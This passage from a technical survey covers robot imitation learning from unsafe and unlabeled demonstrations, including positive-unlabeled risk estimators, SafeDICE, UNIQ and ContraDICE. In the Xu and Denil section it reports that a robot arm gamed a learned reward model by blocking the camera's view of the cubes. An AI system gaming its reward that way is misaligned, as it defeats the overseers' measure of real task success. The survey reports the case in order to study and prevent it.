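| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Most of the gain came from people changing how they moved. With the full data from people who had both types of feedback, removing the filter lowered peg insertion success only from 90 to 88 percent and left circle tracing unchanged. But with half the demonstrations, the filter raised success from 32 to 76 percent on one task and from 36 to 64 percent on the other. Everyone did the round without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

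*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot's past movements to estimate which demonstrated movements it can perform. As the robot trains, a neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the robot's movements. A demonstrated movement that the network reconstructs well resembles something the robot has done, so it gets a high weight in imitation.

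They first tested this on a simulated moving point whose speed limits determine which demonstrations are feasible. When the demonstrations differed only in speed, the feasible ones ended with an average weight of 0.92 and the infeasible ones with 0.14. Early in training, however, the feasible ones also averaged 0.14, because the learner could not yet tell actions it was incapable of from actions it had not tried. On a real four-legged robot that had to pick up an object, the method succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, compared with 6 of 40 without the weights.

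Feasibility scores of this kind don't detect broken constraints. Driving across a wet floor is well within the delivery robot's abilities.

### Explaining failures in words

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can directly identify a cause of failure. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used an early combination of such tools. The system converts images, sound and the robot's state into a written summary, and a language model checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If a subgoal failed, the model searches the earlier events for an execution error. If every subgoal succeeded but the task failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

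The explanations helped a planner recover from failures. In simulation, its new plans fixed 79 percent of execution failures when it was given an explanation, compared with 42 percent when it was not. In one case, a mug did not fit into a coffee machine because a cup was already there. The planner moved the cup first when it had the explanation, but otherwise repeated its original plan.

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained a model specifically to explain failures. The model takes frames from several cameras and a description of the current subtask. To create the training data, they altered successful simulated runs in seven ways, such as loosening the grip, shifting a position or swapping the target object, and used the alteration as the label for the cause of failure. This gave them 49,000 examples from 79 tasks. Across three test datasets, the model scored 10.3 percent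 higher than the next best model, GPT-4o with examples in its prompt.

Later systems changed the training data and the output. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) altered recordings from real robots as well as simulated ones, and trained on step-by-step explanations. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) separates the yes-or-no verdict from the written explanation, so the model can also learn from runs labeled only as successes or failures.

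Zeng and colleagues had annotators label the cause of each real failure as a planning error, a wrong gripper position, a gripper that opened or closed wrongly, or outside interference. A model drafted the longer explanations, and the annotators checked them. The best scores among 16 existing models were 55 percent on multiple-choice questions about diagnosis and correction and 40 percent on open-ended questions.

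*ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh et al., 2026) expanded the four types to ten and corrected inconsistent explanations in that dataset. Its system uses joint and gripper signals to find moments when the robot's movement changes, then describes those signals in words and gives the descriptions to a vision-language model with the matching images. It can also store written lessons from past errors. The table compares how often systems named the right cause, although the tests differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

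| System | Test | Correct cause |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated failures | 88% for execution, 84% for planning |
| Liu and colleagues | 30 real failures | 69% for execution, 79% for planning |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video only | Real recordings averaging 12 seconds | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video only | Real recordings averaging 54 seconds | 39% |
| Dong and colleagues, with stored lessons | Real recordings averaging 12 seconds | 78% |
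| Dong and colleagues, with stored lessons | Real recordings averaging 54 seconds | 60% |

The human labels contain errors too. In Dong and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on the category 94 percent of the time. If each failure has one correct category, at least one annotator is wrong in every disagreement, so the annotators' average error rate is at least 3 percent. It could be higher, because two annotators can agree on the wrong category.

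A learner should therefore treat an automatic diagnosis as evidence. Suppose a model identifies the correct one of the three causes 78 percent of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two, and it attributes the delivery robot's fall to bad execution. This diagnosis raises the probability of bad execution from 22 to 67 percent. If the model were 58 percent accurate, the probability would rise to only 44 percent.

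Accuracy can also fall sharply on unfamiliar data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on the simpler question of whether an attempt succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, where guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, though newer models may do better. Pacaud and colleagues' model scored 0.85 on failures made by editing successful recordings, much like its training data, but 0.50 on one set of natural failures. The labels on edited recordings describe the alteration correctly, but a model trained on them may learn to recognise traces of the editing.

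*Mind2Act World* (2026) sorts failures by the first error the robot could not recover from: faulty perception or reasoning, a good action badly executed, or carrying on without checking the result. Like the categories used by Duan, Zeng and Dong and their colleagues, these describe why a robot did not complete its task. None of them covers a run that completed the task but broke a safety rule, so a delivery robot that skids but still reaches the desk would count as a success.

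## Using unlabeled demonstrations alongside a few labeled ones

Suppose the building manager has flagged 10 runs in which the delivery robot skidded, and the log holds another 1,000 that nobody has checked. The log records the robot's route and speed but not whether it skidded, and the learner cannot see the last column of the table.

| Kind of run | Flagged | Unlabeled | Unlabeled runs that skidded |
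|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, through the lobby | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Slow, through the lobby | 6 | 440 | 90 |
| Corridor | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The simplest approach is to train a classifier that treats every unlabeled run as safe. If each run counts equally, the best classifier calls everything safe, because that gets only the 10 flagged runs wrong. Engineers often correct for this by weighting the flagged set as heavily as the whole unlabeled set. The best classifier then calls every lobby run unsafe, including the 350 slow crossings that went well. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the classifier should call only the fast lobby runs unsafe, which neither weighting achieves.

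### Subtracting the hidden unsafe runs

The correction starts from how the log was made up. Let N(x) be the share of unsafe runs that are of kind x, P(x) the same share for safe runs, and U(x) the share for unlabeled runs. If the mixing proportion η is the fraction of unlabeled runs that are unsafe, then

U(x) = η N(x) + (1 − η) P(x)

This *mixture identity* also holds when x is a single state-action pair and the three terms are visitation distributions. In the example, η is 0.15.

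Let L(x, unsafe) be the penalty for the classifier's answer on x if x is really unsafe, and L(x, safe) the penalty if x is really safe. The average penalty, or *risk*, is

R = η E_N[L(x, unsafe)] + (1 − η) E_P[L(x, safe)]

The second term needs examples known to be safe, which the learner doesn't have. But the identity gives (1 − η)P = U − ηN, so

R = η E_N[L(x, unsafe)] + E_U[L(x, safe)] − η E_N[L(x, safe)]

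Every term now uses flagged or unlabeled runs. The last term cancels the penalties that the middle term wrongly adds when the classifier calls unsafe runs hidden among the unlabeled ones unsafe. The table compares the three ways of scoring a classifier, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Runs the classifier calls unsafe | Uncorrected, each run equal | Uncorrected, each set equal | Corrected |
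|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 15% |
| Fast lobby runs | 7% | 33% | 9% |
| All lobby runs | 50% | 25% | 35% |

The corrected figures match the true error rates on the unlabeled runs. This approach is called *positive-unlabeled learning*, where "positive" means the labeled class, even if that class is the unsafe one.

With unlimited data, the uncorrected classifier would still rank the runs correctly, because its score rises with N/U and the true probability that a run is unsafe is ηN/U. Only the threshold would be wrong. Seo and colleagues rely on this in DexDICE. With few labels, however, a large neural network can memorise which runs were flagged, and changing the threshold won't correct that.

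### When the risk turns negative

Memorising also breaks the corrected formula. Suppose a network gives the ten flagged runs a 99.99 percent chance of being unsafe and every unlabeled run a 1 percent chance. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the first two terms come to about 0.01, and the last is −0.15 × 9.21, or −1.38. The estimated risk is therefore −1.37, but a true risk can't be negative. Further training will lower the estimate by moving the predictions for the ten runs closer to 100 percent, without teaching the network anything about the hidden skids.

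Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fixed this by noticing which part must be wrong. The last two terms together estimate the penalty on safe runs, which is never negative, so they put a floor under it:

R̃ = η E_N[L(x, unsafe)] + max{0, E_U[L(x, safe)] − η E_N[L(x, safe)]}

The algorithm checks the part inside the braces on each small batch of training data. If it is below zero, the algorithm takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorising. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

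Kiryo and colleagues tested the fix on four standard datasets of images, text and numerical data, with 1,000 labeled examples of one class. The version without the floor overfitted badly on all four, and adding the floor stopped the overfitting. They also trained an ordinary classifier on the same 1,000 examples plus between 250 and about 560 labeled examples of the other class. The corrected method, which used unlabeled data instead of those additional labeled examples, beat this classifier on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

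Unlabeled data can therefore replace a fair number of labels. For simple classifiers, Kiryo and colleagues cite a condition under which the corrected method has a better error guarantee than one trained on m labeled examples of the other class. In the robot's case it is

η/√10 + 1/√1000 < (1 − η)/√m

which holds for m up to 115. By this measure, the 1,000 unchecked runs are worth about as much as 115 runs that somebody has watched and confirmed as safe, provided the learner knows η.

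Unsafe runs often make up much less than 15 percent of the data. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops another non-negative estimator for such imbalanced data, where some of the hidden examples are also hard to tell from the other class.

### The mixing proportion

The learner usually doesn't know η, and it can't determine η from the data alone. The robot's log would look the same if only 50 unlabeled runs had skidded, 20 of them fast and 30 slow. The other 40 fast crossings would then have been safe, so a fast crossing would be unsafe one time in three, and the best classifier would label every crossing safe.

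The data do set an upper limit. P(x) can't be negative, so ηN(x) can't exceed U(x) for any kind of run, and η is at most the smallest value of U(x)/N(x). That ratio is 0.06/0.4 = 0.15 for fast lobby runs and 0.73 for slow ones. Jang and colleagues, who set the proportion in SafeDICE this way, show that the smallest ratio equals

η + (1 − η) min P(x)/N(x)

The estimate is therefore correct only if at least one kind of run is always unsafe, as fast crossings are in the example. If a few fast crossings were safe, the estimate would be too high.

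Charles Elkan and Keith Noto proposed an early estimator in 2008 that needs a stronger assumption. A classifier learns to predict whether a run has a flag, and the learner averages its output over flagged runs held back from training. If those runs are all of a kind that is always unsafe, the average is the fraction of unsafe runs that the manager flagged, and dividing the number of flags by it gives the total number of unsafe runs. In the robot's log, 4 of 64 fast crossings and 6 of 446 slow ones have flags, so the average is 0.033 and the estimated total is 302 skids. The true total, including flagged runs, is 160. The estimate is too high because most slow crossings are safe. Kiryo and colleagues call Elkan and Noto's assumption unrealistic. Later estimators generally look for the region where the labeled class is purest, so they only need one such region to exist.

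Ten flags are also a small sample for estimating a ratio. The chance that two or fewer of the ten would be fast crossings is about one in six, and the smallest ratio would then be 30 percent or more.

A less obvious assumption is that the flagged runs are typical of the unsafe ones. A manager may notice only the most dramatic skids. If all ten flags were on fast crossings, the estimate of η would drop to 0.06 and the classifier would treat slow crossings as perfectly safe, even with more unlabeled data.

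The effect of a wrong η depends on the data. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with values up to 20 percent too low or too high. On handwritten digits, larger errors did more harm, and underestimates were worse than overestimates. On the other three datasets, a value 10 percent too high worked as well as the true value or better. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a higher value moves the estimate further from the version that overfits. Even a 20 percent error is small compared with the threefold difference between the two readings of the robot's log.

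### Learners that punish their own successes

In imitation learning, the learner's own attempts are an unlabeled set. In *generative adversarial imitation learning*, an online method, a discriminator learns to tell expert demonstrations from the learner's attempts, and the learner earns reward for attempts that look like the expert's. This works well until the learner starts to succeed. The discriminator still has to label the successful attempts as bad, and it can do so only by using irrelevant details.

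Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the harm done when the discriminator treats the agent's successes as bad examples, using a simulated grid world where the agent follows written instructions. As a diagnostic, they used the true outcome of each attempt to remove the successes from the bad examples, without showing the outcomes to the agent. The table shows success rates with roughly 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations per task, a sixty-fourth of the number behaviour cloning needed to solve that task.

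| Task | Ordinary method | Successes removed | Mismatched instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a named object | 52% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 60% | 98% | 97% |
| Put one object next to another | 27% | 67% | 98% |

The discriminator learned far more from the same failures once the mislabeled successes were removed. A real learner can't check outcomes this way, so Żołna and colleagues used a substitute, shown in the last column. They paired each of the agent's attempts with an instruction it had not been following, so the attempt was almost certainly a failure at that instruction. A second discriminator learned to recognise unfinished demonstrations. The pairing requires a task with many possible goals.

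*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) used the mixture identity instead. It treated the expert's runs as labeled successes and the learner's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures, and trained the discriminator with Kiryo and colleagues' formula. The experiments used 50 to 200 demonstrations on a simulated walker and on a simulated robot arm that had to lift an object or stack two cubes. The walker learned to walk with every method. On lifting, the method with Kiryo and colleagues' formula came close to the expert and beat a heavily regularised version of the standard method. On stacking, it did best by a wide margin but didn't reach the expert's level.

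Their measurements on the lifting task show why. As training went on, the ordinary discriminator kept accepting the expert demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer that it hadn't seen. The corrected discriminator accepted all the demonstrations in both groups. It classified nearly everything as a failure when η was low and as a success when η was high, and 0.5 worked best. Strictly, η should rise as the learner improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed.

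They also used the method to stop a learner from exploiting errors in a reward model trained on scored examples. One robot arm had learned to get high reward by blocking the camera's view of the cubes. The corrected discriminator picks out situations like those in the scored examples, and the learner gets no reward in any other situation.

Xu and Denil also suggest, but do not test, a formula for when the learner has both labeled failures and labeled successes. If the penalty is a simple error rate, the unlabeled terms add up to a constant, leaving ordinary training on the labeled runs. The unlabeled runs can therefore affect the result only if a different penalty is used.

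### Copying the better part of the log

An offline learner can use the same idea to decide which unlabeled actions to copy. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) trains a reward model with the corrected risk for offline reinforcement learning. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) works without learning a reward. It trains a discriminator on a few expert runs and many unlabeled ones, and uses the discriminator's output d as a weight in behaviour cloning.

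The discriminator's input includes the probability that the current policy gives to the action. This helps when the labeled and unlabeled runs cover different situations. For example, if the labeled runs show only the approach to the desk, their states look nothing like those in a departure from the loading door. But if the policy has learned something about driving, its action probabilities can still indicate which departures are competent.

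Xu and colleagues derive the weights by having the policy make the discriminator's task as hard as possible, which makes the discriminator more robust. An unlabeled action gets weight

1/(1 − d)

and a labeled one α − η/(d(1 − d)), where α is a constant that they set to 7.5. They keep d between 0.1 and 0.9, so an unlabeled action that looks expert has a weight of 10 and one that looks bad still has a weight of 1.1. The method turns bad data down but never off.

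In one dataset for a simulated cheetah, expert steps made up 0.3 percent of the unlabeled data. Even with a perfect discriminator, the bad steps would have about 37 times the total weight of the hidden expert steps. The method still scored 44, where an expert scores 100, compared with 25 for cloning the seven labeled runs alone. One reason is that it averages the labeled runs separately, so a confident discriminator gives them more total weight than all the unlabeled runs combined.

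Across 24 datasets that mixed expert runs with random or low-quality ones, the method scored highest on 21, counting one tie. The gain could be large. With one labeled expert run of a simulated hopping robot and nine more hidden among a thousand random runs, it scored 87, while cloning the labeled run scored 24. It came first on only 5 of the 12 datasets with runs of every quality.

Xu and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout, as did *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, although the true value in the cheetah data was 0.003. In practice, these methods use a value of η that happens to work, not an estimate of the proportion of good runs in the log.

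Later work points to two weaknesses. According to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), the discriminator tends to become biased when expert data are far scarcer than unlabeled data, and its method adds a regularising term to the discriminator's training. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that weighting by likeness to the expert undervalues good behaviour in places the expert never went. If every labeled delivery began at the main loading door, for example, a good run from the side door would get a low weight. Its method instead evaluates whether an action is better than what the policy would normally do.

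### When the labeled runs are the unsafe ones

Jang and colleagues adapted discriminator-weighted cloning to negative demonstrations by training the discriminator on flagged unsafe runs and unlabeled ones, so that a high d now means "probably unsafe". The policy then clones only the unlabeled data, with weight 1 − d. Unlike the original weights, these weights can fall to zero.

With a perfect classifier, the delivery robot's runs would get weights of 0 for fast crossings, 0.8 for slow ones and 1 for the corridor. The cloned policy would then take each route as often as it appears in the safe runs, crossing the lobby slowly on 41 percent of trips. A fifth of slow crossings end in a skid, so the policy would skid on 8.4 percent of trips, down from 15 percent for a policy that copied the whole log. It would still skid because it copies slow crossings that avoided a skid by luck.

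The uncorrected classifier that weights each set equally would produce a policy that skids on only 6.6 percent of trips, because the classifier also discourages slow crossings. An accurate classifier helps the learner imitate the safe runs, which is not the same as minimizing danger.

Jang and colleagues tested their adaptation on five simulated tasks, with 10 to 80 flagged runs and 2,000 to 5,000 unlabeled ones. The table shows how often the resulting policies broke the safety constraint. The middle column gives results for a method that learns to prefer every unlabeled run to every flagged one, without accounting for unsafe runs among the unlabeled ones.

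| Task | Cloning all unlabeled runs | Preferring unlabeled to flagged | Discriminator-weighted cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 48% | 48% | 47% |
| Two-legged walking | 22% | 17% | 11% |
| Four-legged walking | 38% | 35% | 34% |
| Driving to a goal past hazards | 38% | 37% | 31% |
| Pressing buttons among obstacles | 49% | 50% | 47% |

Task performance barely changed, except for a small drop on the button task. Using the flagged runs halved violations in two-legged walking but made little difference on the other tasks. The method had the lowest violation rate of the three methods on every task, though it differs from the preference method in more ways than the correction.

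In a separate grid-world test, the labeled and unlabeled sets contained two kinds of unsafe behaviour in different proportions. Jang and colleagues tried five values of η, and discriminator-weighted cloning did not fully recover the safe behaviour at any of them.

The results on two-legged walking also varied widely with η, and some values produced policies that could no longer do the task properly. Part of the reason may be that both Xu and colleagues' discriminator loss and the adapted one can fall below zero. For the percentages in the table, Jang and colleagues tried eight values of η between 0.01 and 0.8 and used the one whose trained policies performed best. The delivery robot's operators could choose η this way only by running several policies on the wet floor and counting the skids.

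## Steering a policy away from unsafe data without new interaction

Discriminator-weighted cloning weights each recorded action separately. A learner can also search for a policy whose overall visitation distribution is far from that of the unsafe runs. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this by training an agent to maximise its reward plus the divergence between the states it visits and the states a bad demonstrator visited. A neural network trained on the demonstrator's states provides the avoidance bonus.

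The delivery robot's log contains no rewards, and simply maximising the distance from its unsafe runs doesn't work.

### A distance with no upper limit

As in the mixture identity, N, U and P are the visitation distributions of the unsafe, unlabeled and safe runs. The usual measure of how far a policy's distribution d lies from N is the KL divergence

D(d ‖ N) = Σ d(s, a) ln [d(s, a) / N(s, a)]

The KL divergence between the state-action pairs a policy visits and those the unsafe policy visits is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the policy ever visits a pair that the unsafe policy never does. The lack of an upper limit does no harm in imitation methods, because they minimise a divergence. Maximising it pushes the policy toward the pairs the unsafe policy visits least, where the data provide the least information. A robot that spent all its time at one pair would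 score 6.9 if the unsafe policy spent a thousandth of its time there and 20.7 if it spent a billionth, but ten flagged runs are too few to distinguish the two cases.

Jang and colleagues consider adding a term that keeps the policy close to the unlabeled data:

minimise −D(d ‖ N) + α D(d ‖ U)

They reject it as unstable because the first term can still become infinite, and the second term doesn't prevent this. For example, unlabeled runs go through the corridor and flagged runs don't, so a single step there makes the first term infinite while the second stays finite. Every policy that uses the corridor then gets the same infinite score, whether or not it reaches the desk.

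Four offline methods get around this problem in different ways. All of them respect the *Bellman flow constraint*, which every visitation distribution satisfies:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states, T gives the transition probabilities, and the sum on the right covers all pairs (s′, a′). The equation means that a policy can spend time in a state only by starting there or arriving from somewhere else. Without it, a learner could choose to be at the desk all the time without ever making the trip there.

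### Subtracting the unsafe runs

SafeDICE avoids maximising anything. Jang and colleagues use the mixture identity to remove the unsafe part of the unlabeled data, and imitate the rest:

minimise D( d ‖ (U − ηN)/(1 − η) )

If η is the true mixing proportion, the distribution on the right is P.

To solve this, they attach a multiplier ν(s) to the flow constraint for each state and rewrite the problem in terms of the ratio w = d/U. ("DICE" stands for distribution correction estimation, a family of methods built on such ratios.) The quantity to maximise over w and minimise over ν is

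(1 − γ) E₀[ν(s)] + E_U[ w (A − ln w) ]

where E₀ averages over starting states and E_U over the unlabeled data, and

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

r(s, a) = ln [ (U − ηN) / ((1 − η)U) ]

The term r works like a reward. It is positive for pairs that safe runs visit more often than the log as a whole does, and negative for pairs they visit less often. For a fixed ν, setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives A − ln w − 1 = 0, so the best ratio is w = exp(A − 1). Substituting this leaves one problem:

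minimise over ν: (1 − γ) E₀[ν(s)] + E_U[ exp(A − 1) ]

This is convex because A is linear in ν. The algorithm trains a discriminator to tell flagged pairs from unlabeled ones, which gives the ratio N/U, and then sets η. It fits ν with a neural network and clones the unlabeled actions, weighting each by w.

If the densities were known exactly, SafeDICE would not need to fit ν. The flow constraint is linear, and U and N both satisfy it if all runs share the same initial-state distribution, so the distribution P left after the subtraction satisfies it too. The best policy then has exactly the distribution P, and its weights are P/U, which are proportional to the weights from accurate discriminator-weighted cloning. Any advantage of SafeDICE must therefore come from its choice of η and how it handles estimation error.

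Jang and colleagues set η to the smallest value of U/N, the upper limit that the data allow. Suppose there are only two cells. Safe runs divide their time between them as (0.5, 0.5), unsafe runs as (0.1, 0.9), and the unlabeled data are an equal mix, (0.3, 0.7). The ratios U/N are 3 and 0.778, so the estimate of η is 0.778 although the true value is 0.5. The subtraction gives

(0.3 − 0.078, 0.7 − 0.7) / 0.222 = (1, 0)

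The learner estimates that safe runs never enter the second cell, although they spend half their time there. The method always subtracts until some cell is empty, whether or not safe runs use that cell.

Jang and colleagues measure this error by the *total variation distance* between the estimated and true safe distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. They state that this distance is at most m/(1 + m), where m is the smallest value of P/N. In the example, m is 0.556, so the bound is 0.36, but the distance is 0.5.

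The mistake is a sign in the appendix. The proof divides by one minus the estimate of η, which equals (1 − η)(1 − m), but the printed denominator is (1 − η)(1 + m). With the right sign,

estimate − P = [m / (1 − m)] (P − N)

so the error is m/(1 − m) times the distance between the safe and unsafe policies. In the example this is 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. The result that the error vanishes as m goes to zero still stands, and at m = 0.01 the error is at most about 1 percent. The corrected formula also gives the direction of the error. The estimate starts at the safe policy and moves further away from the unsafe one, so the learner will be too cautious.

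Estimation errors can instead make η too small. The algorithm computes the ratio as 1/c − 1, where c is the discriminator's output, and takes the minimum over all unlabeled pairs, so a single overconfident output determines η. If c reaches 0.99 for one pair, the estimate of η is about 0.01 and SafeDICE subtracts almost nothing.

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on the same five simulated tasks as discriminator-weighted cloning. SafeDICE had a lower average cost and broke the constraint less often than all four alternatives on every task. Its task performance was lower only on the button task, which they expected because the safe runs there earned less reward. On the pole-balancing task, the worst tenth of its runs were no better than those of other methods, because some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. η was tuned for discriminator-weighted cloning but not for SafeDICE.

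### Letting the reward and the policy cooperate

At best, SafeDICE reproduces the safe runs in the log. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, return to the idea of getting as far as possible from the unsafe runs, but they measure distance differently. They choose a policy π and a reward r together to

minimise E_N[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r)

The first two terms favour a reward that is low on unsafe runs and high on the policy's own behaviour. H is the causal entropy, and ψ penalises extreme rewards.

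Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning chooses a reward that widens the gap between the expert and the learner, and trains the policy to close it. UNIQ chooses both the reward and the policy to widen the gap between the learner and the unsafe runs, which Hoang and colleagues call cooperative training.

The penalty determines the measure of distance. Suppose ψ is half the sum of squared rewards. For a given policy with visitation distribution d, the best reward is then

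r = d − N

and the reward terms reduce to −½ Σ (d − N)². The squared distance between two probability distributions is never more than 2, so the objective can't run off to infinity as the KL divergence does. But this reward is positive for anything the policy does more often than the unsafe runs did. If the robot starts to loiter by the loading door, loitering becomes more rewarding. The starting point can therefore affect where training ends up.

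Hoang and colleagues express the reward through a function Q, where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The best policy for a given Q chooses actions with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Its expected reward plus entropy then adds up to the value of the starting state, which leaves a search over Q alone:

minimise E_N[r] − (1 − γ) E₀[V(s)] + ψ(r)

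This objective is neither convex nor concave in Q. The proof that it is equivalent to the original problem requires a penalty that never decreases as the reward rises, but a squared penalty decreases while the reward is negative. The paper prints the penalty as t − t², which would encourage extreme rewards, so the sign is presumably a mistake.

The flagged runs are too few to estimate E_N[r] well, so UNIQ computes it from the unlabeled data, weighting each pair by an estimate of N/U. Finally, it clones the unlabeled actions, weighting each by exp(Q − V).

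This can make the estimate of E_N[r] independent of the quality of the unlabeled data. Hoang and colleagues say it makes the result independent too, but the final policy still depends on the data's quality. Weighted cloning learns a policy proportional to μ(a | s) exp Q(s, a), where μ(a | s) is the probability that the operators in the log chose action a in state s, so it can't learn a safe action that none of them took. In one simulated driving task, UNIQ's average cost rose from 15 to 31 to 53 as the safe share of the log fell from 1/2 to 1/5 to 1/17.

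The table compares four ways of training on a simulated safety benchmark, with a log of 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe runs. Each entry gives the average return followed by the average cost. The cost limit is 50 for the task where the car presses buttons and 25 for the other tasks.

| Task | Cloning the whole log | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Training on safe runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reaching goals | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 | 25.9 / 26.0 |
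| Car, reaching goals | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 | 26.2 / 23.6 |
| Simple robot, pressing buttons | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 | 16.4 / 29.1 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 | 4.4 / 56.7 |

UNIQ reduced the cost by between 40 and 84 percent compared with cloning, but it met the limit on only one of the four tasks. It also lost the most return on that task, scoring more than a third below a policy trained on safe runs. The agent pressed many buttons in the flagged runs, so moving away from them also means pressing fewer.

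SafeDICE did barely better than cloning the whole log. A discriminator overconfident about a few pairs would produce this pattern, though the paper doesn't examine why it occurred. UNIQ also had lower costs on two datasets that Jang and colleagues supplied from their own experiments.

UNIQ did much better when the rule was a speed limit. With five flagged runs, a simulated cheetah had an average cost of zero and kept about 97 percent of the safe runs' return, while SafeDICE's cost was 554 against a limit of 25. A run that is too fast differs from a safe one at nearly every step, so the learner can avoid the unsafe runs without abandoning the task. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) appears to present the published version of the method.

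### Subtracting one divergence from another

UNIQ has no examples of success. ContraDICE, which Hoang and colleagues introduced in 2025 for learning from good and bad runs together, has at least one. If G and B are the visitation distributions of the good and bad runs, the objective is to

minimise D(d ‖ G) − α D(d ‖ B)

where α sets how strongly the policy moves away from the bad runs. A difference of two convex functions usually isn't convex. This one is, for any α up to 1, as writing out the divergences shows:

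D(d ‖ G) − α D(d ‖ B)

= Σ d ln d − Σ d ln G − α Σ d ln d + α Σ d ln B

= (1 − α) Σ d ln d + Σ d (α ln B − ln G)

The first sum is convex when 1 − α is nonnegative, because x ln x is convex, and the second sum is linear in d. (The paper's appendix omits the logarithms of B and G, which doesn't affect convexity.) The proof works because both divergences contain the same term, d ln d. Hoang and colleagues note that other common divergences lack this cancellation and can leave the objective concave in regions the good runs never visit.

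Convexity doesn't limit the distance, though. If good runs use the corridor and bad ones never do, ln B is minus infinity there, and any policy that uses the corridor gets an infinitely good score. In practice, the method depends on its discriminators giving finite estimates.

If the learner could choose any distribution, ignoring the flow constraint, the solution would be

d ∝ G · (G/B)^(α/(1 − α))

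Suppose we divide the space into three cells: (1) the areas near the door and the desk, which every run passes through, (2) the corridor, and (3) the lobby. Good runs divide their time among these cells as (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and bad runs as (0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

| Weight α | Shared stretches | Corridor | Lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
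| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.000 |

At a weight of 0.5, the time in the lobby falls almost to zero, as intended. But the time on the shared stretches also falls by half, even though good and bad runs spend equal time there. The fractions of time must sum to 1, so increasing the corridor's share reduces all the others. The flow constraint limits this reduction because the robot has to pass the loading door to get to the corridor. However, the robot can still linger in the corridor and reach the desk late.

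For training, Hoang and colleagues rewrite the objective around the distribution U of the good and unlabeled runs combined:

minimise (1 − α) D(d ‖ U) − E_d[Ψ], with Ψ = ln(G/U) − α ln(B/U)

Ψ is a reward for resembling the good runs and differing from the bad ones, and the divergence keeps the policy near the recorded data. Two discriminators estimate the ratios. Converting this to a search over Q, as in UNIQ, produces the term

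exp( (Ψ − r) / (1 − α) )

where r is again the reward implied by Q. This term can grow very fast, so they replace the part that depends on r with a straight line that never lies above it, using the inequality eᵗ ≥ 1 + t.

The new objective is convex in Q but has no lower bound. It is the policy's expected reward minus the expected reward on the recorded data, with each recorded reward weighted by exp(Ψ/(1 − α)). In the three-cell example with α = 0.5, these weights average 2.125, so raising every reward by 1 adds 1 to the first term and 2.125 to the second, which lowers the objective by 1.125. A penalty of r²/2 on the reward r stops the objective from falling indefinitely. The final policy is trained by cloning recorded actions with weights that increase with Q.

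Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets covering walking and running, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks, none of which had a safety constraint. It averaged 94 on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score, and it scored highest on 17 of the datasets. The best existing method, which uses only good and unlabeled runs, averaged 57, and SafeDICE averaged 20.

They also adapted discriminator-weighted cloning to use both good and bad runs, but it averaged only 9. The adapted weights divide by the difference between two discriminator outputs, which can be zero, so the low score is probably due more to the adaptation than to the data.

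Hoang and colleagues used a different α for each task, and an operator with only logged data would have no obvious way to choose one. *DualCOIL*, a later paper, describes the same objective in nearly the same words and appears to be the published version of their paper.

### Following fast runs where safe ones have been

The runs that skidded were also the fastest way to the desk, and the methods above treat that only as something to avoid. DexDICE, from November 2026, imitates the fast runs but only where safe runs have been. If F is the visitation distribution of the fast, possibly unsafe runs, the policy must

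minimise D(d ‖ F), subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever P(s, a) = 0

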